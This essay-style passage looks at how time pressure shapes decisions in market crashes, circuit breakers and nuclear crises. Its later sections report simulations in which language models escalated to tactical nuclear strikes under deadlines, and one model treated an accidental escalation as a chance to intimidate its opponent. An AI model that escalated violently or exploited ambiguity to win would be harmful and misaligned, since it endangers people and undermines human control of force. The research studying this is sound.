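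A larger false alarm came on 7 April 2025, when shares were falling over President Trump's new tariffs. Someone apparently misread a remark by Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, and a headline spread that Trump was considering a 90-day pause. The market swung by about 8% in half an hour (Axios, *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report*, 2025). According to PolitiFact, trading desks began circulating the headline at 10:09 a.m., and an X account that had posted the claim said it was only repeating "what the market was reacting to". At about 10:14 the business channel CNBC mentioned the headline to explain why shares were rising, according to a report linked by Axios. Reuters then published it, citing CNBC (WGBH, 2025). The White House had denied it by 10:38.

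A trader looking for corroboration would have found a rising market and reports from a television channel and a news agency, all of which traced back to one unsourced claim. Repeated readings from one satellite cause the same problem, but here the price movement had itself become one of the sources.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested similar checks in a simulated market where language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, did some of the trading. When every model waited for a second source before acting on news, a fake headline had no effect on their trading. The headline still crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs when the check failed for a random quarter of 800 models, and in 88% of runs when it failed for half of 400 models. The check failed for about 200 models in both cases, which suggests that the number of models affected mattered more than their share of the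 group.

A second set of controls, simple rules outside the language model that stopped a trader that had lost too much, worked better. With these rules in place, no run crashed, even when the source check failed for half the models. The rules didn't make the trader sell what it held, since forced sales would have pushed the price down further. A language model can then spend more time processing the news, because the rules that have to act fast don't need to interpret it. These results come only from a simulation, and the crash rates depend on how many traders of other kinds the designers included.

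### Circuit breakers and price limits

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading for a set time after prices move by a set amount. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that US exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Under the rules in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts apply only until 3:25 p.m.

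After the 2010 crash, regulators also introduced a system to protect individual shares, called limit up-limit down. It sets a band around each share's average price over the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, the share stops trading for five minutes. Euronext also uses price bands. When an order would push a price out of its band, the exchange either fills only the part that fits or stops trading and holds an auction to find a new price.

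On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the opening after losses in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds that day (*Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*). Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares. Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by comparing the two. With some of the underlying shares halted or not yet open, they couldn't tell what a fund was worth, so they offered very low prices or none, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. Each halt gave people time to assess one share or fund, but it also removed a price that others were using to value something else.

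South Korea has recently used its trading halts more than almost any other country. One kind, called a "sidecar", suspends only program trading, for five minutes, after futures on the main share index have moved by 5% for at least a minute. The other, a full circuit breaker, stops all trading for 20 minutes after the main index, the KOSPI, has been down 8% for a minute (Herald Business, *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone*, 2026).

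Seven of the 13 circuit breakers triggered on the KOSPI by mid-July 2026 occurred that year, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). The first of the seven followed the closing of the Strait of Hormuz in March, and several later ones coincided with falls in technology shares. Park (2026) reports in *Unprecedented Market Panic* that circuit breakers were triggered on consecutive days for the first time on 28 and 29 July. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counts 43 sidecars by the end of that month, compared with 26 in all of 2008, a crisis year. The exchange activated another on 23 November, for the second session in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

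Industry officials told Lee that shares had often kept falling after a sidecar until the full breaker stopped them. But by then the KOSPI had had at most nine full halts that year, so about four out of five sidecars didn't lead to one. This doesn't prove that sidecars work, because some may have followed sharp rises, and many falls of 5% would have stopped short of 8% anyway.

### The magnet effect

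A trading halt gives people time to think once it begins, but the prospect of one creates a deadline. A trader who expects a halt has to sell before it starts or wait until trading resumes, and if enough traders reason this way, their selling sets off the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, 1994) models how the prospect of a trading halt can make traders sell sooner. A large trader normally splits a sale into parts, because selling everything at once pushes the price down. If a halt might prevent the later parts, it can be better to sell everything early at a worse price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the market is down 4% and the exchange will halt trading at 7%. Ten funds each plan to sell half their shares now and half in an hour, and each half-sale lowers the market by 0.2 percentage points. The first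 round takes the market to 6% down. If new buyers bring it back to 4% down before the second round, it never falls further than 6%. But if the funds fear a halt and all sell everything now, their sales are enough to take the market to 8% down, which triggers the halt at 7%.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reach the same result through a different mechanism. In their model, investors disagree about how well shares will do, and the optimists borrow to buy more. While the market is open, the optimists can sell a little each time the price drops to stay able to repay. They can't sell during a halt, so they have to reduce their debts before it starts. As the price nears the threshold for a halt, they sell to the pessimists, who will pay less. Trading surges, prices swing more widely, and a halt becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues also found signs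 of this in market data. In their model, halts can still help when much of the trading is irrational speculation, and the paper doesn't conclude that exchanges should abolish them.

Investors without debts have less reason to hurry, much like a country whose missiles are safe at sea.

The best-known example is from China, where exchanges began using a circuit breaker with two thresholds close together on 4 January 2016. The table compares this case with the four US market-wide halts of March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

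| Halt | First threshold | Next threshold | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5%, for 15 minutes | 7%, for the rest of the day | Reached 7% less than ten minutes after reopening |
| China, 7 January 2016 | As above | As above | Reached 7% less than five minutes after reopening |
| US, 9 March 2020 | 7%, for 15 minutes | 13%, for 15 minutes | Closed 7.6% down |
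| US, 12 March 2020 | As above | As above | Closed 9.5% down |
| US, 16 March 2020 | As above | As above | Closed 12.0% down |
| US, 18 March 2020 | As above | As above | Closed 5.2% down |

On 7 January, the Chinese trading day lasted about half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the circuit breakers that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed the discovery of fair prices and had a magnet effect near the thresholds. However, investors had other reasons to sell that week. The Chinese currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

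The difference between the two countries fits the theory fairly well, because traders in China had much more reason to hurry after the first halt. Another fall of two percentage points there would stop investors from selling until the next day. In the US, the second halt required a further fall of six points and would have lasted only 15 minutes. None of the four American falls reached 13%, the level that would have triggered it.

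Studies of price limits on single shares also have mixed results. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices in Taiwan sped up as they approached the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. *On the magnet effect of price limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where a share that hits its limit goes into a short auction. Spanish traders knew they could still trade within minutes, so they had little to gain by rushing.

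The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also found no magnet effect in its study of market-wide halts. Global Trading's *Circuit breakers effective tool to manage volatility* reports that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, and that prices steadied afterwards. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, but the finding about traders' behaviour is hard to dismiss because it tests the theory directly. A few badly designed breakers, like China's, could still produce the effect without it showing in an average.

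All these studies face the same difficulty, which is that a market already down 6.9% would probably be falling fast even without a halt at 7%. Researchers need to compare it with a market that fell as far on similar news with no halt ahead, and such cases are scarce. The evidence seems to me to favour a real effect that is strongest where a halt is long and the next threshold is near, and weak or absent where trading soon resumes.

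*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) raises a related problem with halts at a fixed time, such as the hour before an event that people are betting on. Traders can rush in before the cut-off, and early knowledge of whether the halt will happen on schedule becomes valuable. The halt may make the final hour quieter only by moving the trouble earlier.

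### Auctions and deliberate delays

Halts deal with a crash after it has started. Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions to remove the reason for the race for speed. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then find the single price at which the number of shares sought matches the number offered. Orders would count equally regardless of when they arrived within the interval.

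A lead of 10 microseconds would then help only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which would happen about one time in 10,000. The market maker with the outdated £10.00 offer would nearly always have time to cancel it. If it didn't, the five rivals would have to outbid one another, and most of the 2p would go to the market maker. Programs could also spend thousands of times longer on analysis without falling behind, but a tenth of a second is still shorter than a person's reaction time.

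Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut what investors pay through the spread by 17%. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) also told the CFTC that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because more offers would be waiting at each price. That prediction is harder to check because the major exchanges have not adopted batching. Taiwan's exchange, which had held auctions every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

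Some exchanges have tried deliberate delays, or speed bumps, instead. Delaying every message equally doesn't change which firm's message arrives first, so a delay helps only if some actions are exempt. IEX, a US exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of cable, but updates the prices of some waiting orders without delay, so fast traders can't trade against them at outdated prices. Other proposals would let market makers cancel orders immediately while everyone else waits. In 2020 the SEC rejected one from the exchange company Cboe, saying Cboe had not shown that the different treatment was fair.

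Slower trading isn't always better for investors. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange lets market makers update their offers sooner but exposes them to more races. In that model, the faster exchange widens spreads only when news arrives often relative to ordinary customers. A delay that helps under those conditions could therefore raise investors' costs when news is less frequent.

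### What an exchange can do that states can't

Writers who warn of a "flash war" between automated forces borrow the idea from the flash crash of 2010. The comparison helps show how programs that each follow a sensible rule can drive one another to extremes, but it is much less useful as a guide to remedies.

An exchange can halt trading for everyone on it at once, so no trader has to worry that a rival is still trading there. No authority can impose a similar pause on two hostile states. A state that stops to check does so without stopping others, as the market makers who withdrew in 2010 did, except that its opponent may use the time to attack. Even in markets, halts work less well when traders can go elsewhere. In a second version of Subrahmanyam's model, a halt in one market drives traders to another.

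Exchanges can also undo mistakes, which is impossible after a missile strike. They cancelled the worst trades of May 2010, and the market recovered from the false tweet in ten minutes.

In one respect, the comparison with trading overstates the risk of war. Traders race because the first to act makes a profit, and this happens hundreds of times a day in a single share. The fastest can profit even from a false report. A government that attacks on a false alarm gains nothing similar and starts a war it could have avoided.

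States can still agree in peacetime to slow themselves down, for instance by keeping missile submarines away from each other's coasts. An exchange enforces a trading halt by refusing orders, but a government that suspected during a crisis that the other side was breaking such an agreement would have to decide for itself whether to keep complying.

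## AI in international crises: forecasts and simulations

No government has yet handled a nuclear crisis in which AI did much of the sensing, so the evidence about what would happen comes from forecasts and games. Forecasters disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how AI would change the time leaders have to decide. Some assume that machines will start fighting before leaders know about it, some that leaders will give up decision time through choices they make in peacetime, and others that software will recognise a launch sooner and leave everyone longer to think. Language models have played most of the recent games, which makes it harder to tell how far the results apply to people.

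### How leaders could run out of time

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarises two well-known warnings before running his own simulation. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has argued in two books that algorithms could outpace human deliberation. James Johnson argued in *AI and the Bomb* that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the signalling that keeps nuclear powers from misreading each other.

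Scharre's best-known scenario is the "flash war". Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with drones programmed to return fire. One drone mistakes a turn for an attack and shoots, the others shoot back, and both sides lose ships before anyone can contact a minister. Leaders still have as much time as before to decide about a wider war, but they can no longer prevent the first battle.

A skirmish between machines can escalate this way only if both governments have let their machines fire without human approval and both treat the skirmish as a reason to fight on. They may choose not to fight on. Kennedy did not retaliate when a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, and a lost drone is easier to overlook than a dead pilot. The danger is greater if the machines can hit something a government can't do without, such as an early-warning radar.

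The opacity Johnson describes makes the time pressure worse. A leader who sees enemy drones change course may not know whether a commander or the software ordered it. The leader then needs longer to interpret events, while faster weapons leave less time to decide.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who held a senior Pentagon post from 2022 to 2024, describes how fear of faster war could change nuclear policy long before any crisis. If AI speeds up conventional war, he writes, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, or fear dying in a strike on the capital. They might then adopt launch on warning, or pre-delegation, which means giving commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons. Fear alone might lead them to do this, even if AI never makes war much faster.

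This argument has a gap, because a conventional campaign that lasts four days instead of four weeks (invented figures) still leaves days to decide. The deadline shrinks to minutes only if the attack threatens the leaders themselves, their nuclear weapons or the links between them. Horowitz makes part of this objection himself, noting that war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat and that leaders generally dislike tying their own hands. His main exception is a country that runs nuclear and conventional forces through the same command system, where an attack on one could disable the other.

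### Buying back time

Horowitz also argues that faster recognition of a missile launch could "buy back time for the decision-maker", who could then think slowly and analytically instead of reacting. Strategic Command's supporters make the same claim about processing time. On Blair's timetable, the gain is at most about three minutes.

Horowitz adds an account of how trust in a new technology changes. At first people expect too much of it and stop looking for errors, which is automation bias. After some accidents they trust it less than it deserves, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. Each stage has a different effect on the time available. In the base example, where software cuts processing from 4 minutes to 1 and the deadline is minute 20, the stages might look like this (the checking times are invented):

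| Stage | Minutes spent checking | Minutes left to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Old equipment | 4 | 10 |
| Too much trust in the software | 1 | 16 |
| Too little trust | 9 | 8 |
| About the right amount | 4 | 13 |

Leaders would have the most time to deliberate, 16 minutes, at the most dangerous stage, when nobody had properly checked that an attack was happening. More time to deliberate is therefore a poor measure of safety if it comes from skipping checks.

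Horowitz calls his three stages a conceptual model and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through the cycle of hype and disappointment. I doubt that nuclear warning can fully reach the last stage. People trust a calculator because they have used one thousands of times and could have noticed its errors. Warning officers see many false signals, so they could learn how well the software dismisses those. But they have never seen a real attack, and engineers would have to train the software largely on simulated ones. Even if the software handled false signals well, officers would know little about whether it would recognise a real attack.

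### Whether a secure force settles the matter

Horowitz thinks the choice between these outcomes depends mainly on how confident a government is in its second-strike forces. A more confident government has less reason to accept unreliable automation in exchange for speed. He expects Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by such automation than the United States.

According to most accounts, Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed the country's leaders. If it detected nuclear explosions and the General Staff did not answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. More recently, Russia has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers.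 The US Air Force chose to keep a crew in its new B-21 bomber for nuclear missions.

Perimeter also shows why dangerous automation and hurried decisions are different problems. A Soviet leader who believed that retaliation would follow even after his death had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and could wait to see whether the missiles were real. The system may have given him more time, but it also introduced the risk of a malfunction.

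American policy fits Horowitz's claim less well. The United States could wait and retaliate from its submarines, but it keeps the option of launching on warning. The claim concerns AI, though, which officials in Washington have treated cautiously.

His explanation is also hard to separate from another he offers, that autocrats distrust their own soldiers and so may like machines that can't disobey. Russia and North Korea are autocracies, while the United States, Britain and France are democracies with submarines at sea. Telling the two explanations apart would require observing an autocracy with a secure force or a democracy without one, and with only nine nuclear states there are few such cases.

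AI could also change how secure a force is. Drones and software might track the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and seabed sensors might detect submarines passing through narrow waters. One country's faster sensing would then leave another country less time to decide.

The advantage an attacker gains from faster detection depends on everything that happens afterward. In an example with invented numbers, a missile truck parks for 60 minutes at a time. An attacker needs 40 minutes to find it and send its position to a missile crew, and the missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive, so the truck leaves 10 minutes before impact. If software cuts those 40 minutes to 10, the missile arrives 20 minutes before the truck is due to leave. But if the defender responds by moving the truck every 25 minutes, even instant detection would not help, because the missile's flight takes 30 minutes.

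The attacker would also have to hit nearly every truck. With 50 trucks and a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them is about 8%, assuming the attempts are independent. Horowitz makes the same argument without numbers, and he also doubts that small underwater drones could follow submarines for long. He adds that the risk would rise if batteries and communications, as well as AI, improved faster than experts expect.

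Long before an attacker can find a government's missiles, that government may be unsure what the attacker's software can detect and put the missiles on higher alert as a precaution. A country's confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike still seems to me the best single guide to whether it can safely wait. That confidence is a weaker guide to whether the country will wait, and better sensors could erode it.

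Horowitz gives no probabilities. Armed forces have barely begun to use AI in this area, so in his view the evidence hardly supports even a weak claim about its effect on nuclear stability.

### Moving before understanding

These forecasts mostly concern the decision to use force. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, Dennis Phua worries about smaller, earlier decisions. Leaders need less confidence to respond to an event than to say what it means, so faster warning may prompt them to raise alert levels or move ships while they are still guessing.

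His example is China's military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Sensors showed the ships and aircraft clearly enough, but governments in the region still could not be sure whether the exercise was a political message, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war.

Acting early can be rational. If an unnecessary alert does 1 unit of harm and being caught unprepared does 20 (invented figures), it makes sense to raise the alert whenever the chance of attack is above about 5%, though nobody would start a war at that level. Suppose signs of unusual activity take six hours to push the estimated chance past 5%, and working out what the other side intends takes two days. Leaders raise the alert after six hours and then spend 42 hours not knowing what they are responding to. If AI cuts the six hours to one but working out intent still takes two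 days, leaders act five hours sooner, and the period in which both sides react to each other without understanding grows to 47 hours.

A precaution such as going on alert can also make later evidence less informative. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an opponent planning an attack would send more ships, and a 20% chance that one with no such plan would. Seeing the ships then raises the estimated chance of an attack from 10% to 31%. But an opponent that has just seen its rival go on alert might send ships in self-defence 60% of the time even if it has no plan to attack. The same ships should then raise the estimate only to 13%. Analysts who overlook the effect of their own side's alert will still estimate 31%, and may recommend a further precaution.

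Kennedy's secrecy in 1962 avoided this problem, because the Soviets had no American precautions to react to until he was ready. When leaders do want to act early, Phua suggests asking whether a response is visible, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments they can't easily drop, and whether it narrows their later options. He would like procedures that treat an internal alert differently from a public deployment. This seems sensible, though a visible move can also gain time. Sending submarines to sea makes them harder to destroy, so their government can wait longer, but an opponent may still see it as preparation for war.

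Phua offers no data, and his one recent example did not lead to war. The American warnings about Ukraine are a partial counterexample, since publishing them does not seem to have made Russia attack sooner. His argument is strongest where neither side has yet decided to attack and each can see the other's preparations.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear states. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

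On each turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention, and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. A first tactical nuclear strike scored 450, and a threat to destroy cities scored 850. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

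Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and whoever held more territory then won. Deadlines raised GPT-5.2's median peak from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with deadlines.

| Scenario | Deadline (turns) | GPT-5.2's peak score |
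|---|---|---|
| Shift in power between the two states | None | 175 to 450 |
| Test of an alliance | None | 125 to 250 |
| Race for mineral deposits | 15 | 450 to 725 |
| Standoff over a territory | 12 | 850 to 950 |
| Survival of the regime | 20 | 725 to 1,000 |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 | 950 to 1,000 |

GPT-5.2 made at least one tactical nuclear strike in all eight games with deadlines and in one of the five open-ended games. Payne counts both sides of the open-ended game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which makes the open-ended rate one in six, or 17%. If the games were independent and the deadline made no difference, a split this lopsided would happen about once in 143 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the sample is small.

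The differences between the scenarios are a more serious problem, because Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. In the first-strike scenario, the models read that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the regime scenario, they read an instruction to consider all options, with a reference to the nuclear taboo. A model that uses nuclear weapons after reading such prompts may simply be following them. GPT-5.2 also faced Gemini much more often in the deadline games.

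The race for minerals is the best evidence that the deadline mattered, because nothing in that scenario's text encouraged a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games in that scenario and won both. On the last turn of one, its stated reasoning was that it was behind, that "there is no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat. Payne also mentions earlier runs of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those runs would be a better comparison than most of the published games, but he does not include them among the 21.

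### What kind of deadline this was

The models had as much time to think on each turn in the deadline games as in the games without a deadline, and they went through the same steps. The deadline limited the number of turns and determined who won. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about haste, but it does show what one model did when waiting stopped being useful.

Bernanke's rule for investors predicts something similar. A player that holds back may learn something or find a better move if another turn is coming. On the final turn, waiting gains nothing, so a losing player has no reason to hold back unless it has goals besides the score.

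The rules of the game made this worse. A strike on the last turn gained territory, and the game ended before anyone could retaliate. Payne's deadlines therefore differ from those in a missile attack, where a president who fires at minute 17 of Blair's timetable still faces what happens at minute 27.

The other two models hardly reacted to deadlines. Claude's average action scored 187 without a deadline and 198 with one, and Gemini's went from 183 to 180. GPT-5.2 was unusually restrained without a deadline, but its average rose from 78 to 200 with one, about level with the other two. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, in which people rate a model's answers, had taught the model a restraint that could give way under pressure. He says he can't prove this from outside the company.

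Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale nuclear wars came from the game's accident rule. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case, one step below full-scale war, and several tactical strikes in the other, three steps below. Gemini was the only model to choose full-scale nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

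Only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and the models sometimes tried to benefit from this. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated that as an opportunity. Since 86% of the games included at least one accident, a way to convince the opponent that an escalation was a mistake might have mattered more than extra turns.

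None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. More time is useful in a crisis mainly if someone uses it to look for a way out, as Kennedy's advisers did when they dropped the idea of an air strike in favor of a blockade.

### Later and larger tests

All three models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with their successors. The closest work is a large set of single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and asked each version of a scenario five times, for about 380,000 answers.

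No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers about escalation. They recommended threatening nuclear use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. By contrast, 95% of Payne's games had at least one tactical nuclear strike. Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. A model with a 2% chance of choosing a nuclear strike on each turn would do so at least once in 26% of 15-turn games. The rest probably comes from Payne's rules, which rewarded escalation, and from having an opponent that escalated too.

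Jensen and colleagues tested alarming language but not deadlines. They added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and strikes by 4.2 percentage points, and made no significant difference to five of the eight models. Alarming language alone therefore had a much smaller effect on GPT-5.2 than the combination of scenario, opponent and deadline had in Payne's games.

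The most useful finding about time is that a model asked each escalation question five times gave the same answer every time for only 43% of them. For 24% of the questions, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some occasions and something milder on others. Staff who asked only once would not know that the answers varied. If they asked five times, they would then have to spend part of a short crisis deciding which answer to believe.

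*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives another reason for caution about Payne's result. Its games differ from Payne's in that language models could go to war in any of several periods. Of 52 wars in the basic version, 51 began in the first period. When the game had a known end, wars tended to start somewhat later. GPT-5.2 behaved a little like this in one of Payne's 20-turn games, holding back for 18 turns before launching a large attack on the 19th. A fixed deadline can delay a fight as well as provoke one, because each side knows how long it can wait.

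In earlier studies, AI models escalated even without a deadline. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and others in which every model tested escalated and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including some built to reason at length before answering, so more time to reason did not reliably make models more careful.

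### Games with human players

People have played far fewer of these games. RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes one in which experts played out a crisis in East Asia between countries with highly automated forces. The speed of the automated systems led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND's researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. This supports Scharre's path, but one game can only show that such escalation is possible.

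The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, later ran crisis games in which players faced a nuclear-armed opponent with varying AI capabilities. Players generally tried to contain the crisis whatever they knew about the opponent's AI. This result may be compatible with RAND's, since machines could act by themselves in RAND's game, while the CSIS players kept control of the important moves.

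Only a direct comparison with people can show whether models are a good stand-in for them. Payne cites one by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who put language models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and changed their choices when the researchers changed the scenario. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Payne had human answers to compare with those of their models.

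If models are more aggressive than experts, Payne's games probably overstate how readily human leaders would use nuclear weapons. The games are more informative about software that might advise those leaders, though such software may behave quite differently when it has no game to win.

None of the games described here gave human teams the same crisis and the same sensor reports while randomly varying both how soon the reports arrived and the last moment when a decision could still be useful. An experiment like that could address this report's question by showing whether teams used an early report to deliberate or to act.

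### What nuclear forces use now

Public evidence about AI in nuclear systems is thin because the equipment is secret. Nuclear powers have automated parts of their warning and communication systems since the 1960s, mostly with software that follows fixed rules. Horowitz judges that it is too early to assess the use of modern machine learning. General Cotton's 2024 call for AI in nuclear command and control shows what Strategic Command wanted, but not how much it has installed.

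Conventional forces are further ahead than nuclear forces in adopting AI, as the use of Maven in the war with Iran shows. This matters for nuclear decisions even if nuclear systems stay old-fashioned, because the same satellites and analysts may supply information to both.

Governments have been clearer about what they won't do. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

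Horowitz expected governments with less secure forces to be less willing to sign a formal agreement of this kind. Russia and Pakistan, two of the countries he thinks might be tempted to automate, are among the seven that have made promises. They may be less tempted than he supposes, or the promises may be too loose to constrain them much. A general promise is much easier to make than an agreement restricting particular systems.

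### What "human involvement" leaves open

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi extended the idea to other weapons, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report of Bessent's interview after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

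In describing the agreement, Bessent said that people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. The first version would require a person to take part each time a ship's defences fired at a drone, while the second might leave that to the machine. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

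Neither version sets a minimum time for the decision. A president who chose to launch on warning after a two-minute briefing would satisfy both. An officer who approved a machine's target after 20 seconds might too, and so might a commander who gave software permission months in advance to fire whenever certain conditions were met. A person who could only press "yes" before a timer ran out would also be involved.

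An agreement to protect decision time would need different terms. It might prohibit giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, or require a minimum number of people to confirm a warning by separate means. Either term would be difficult for outsiders to verify.

The understandings reached during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 may do more to give people time to decide than the statements on human control. The two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

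A quick call can shorten verification in a way that better sensors can't, because the other side can explain what it intended. If a drone fires by mistake, its owner can say so before the victim has decided how to respond. Horowitz proposes something similar, modelled on a Cold War agreement between the American and Soviet navies about incidents at sea. He warns that it is hard to show that a software error really was one. A deliberate attacker would make the same call, so officers receiving it would want evidence, such as seeing the remaining drones turn back.
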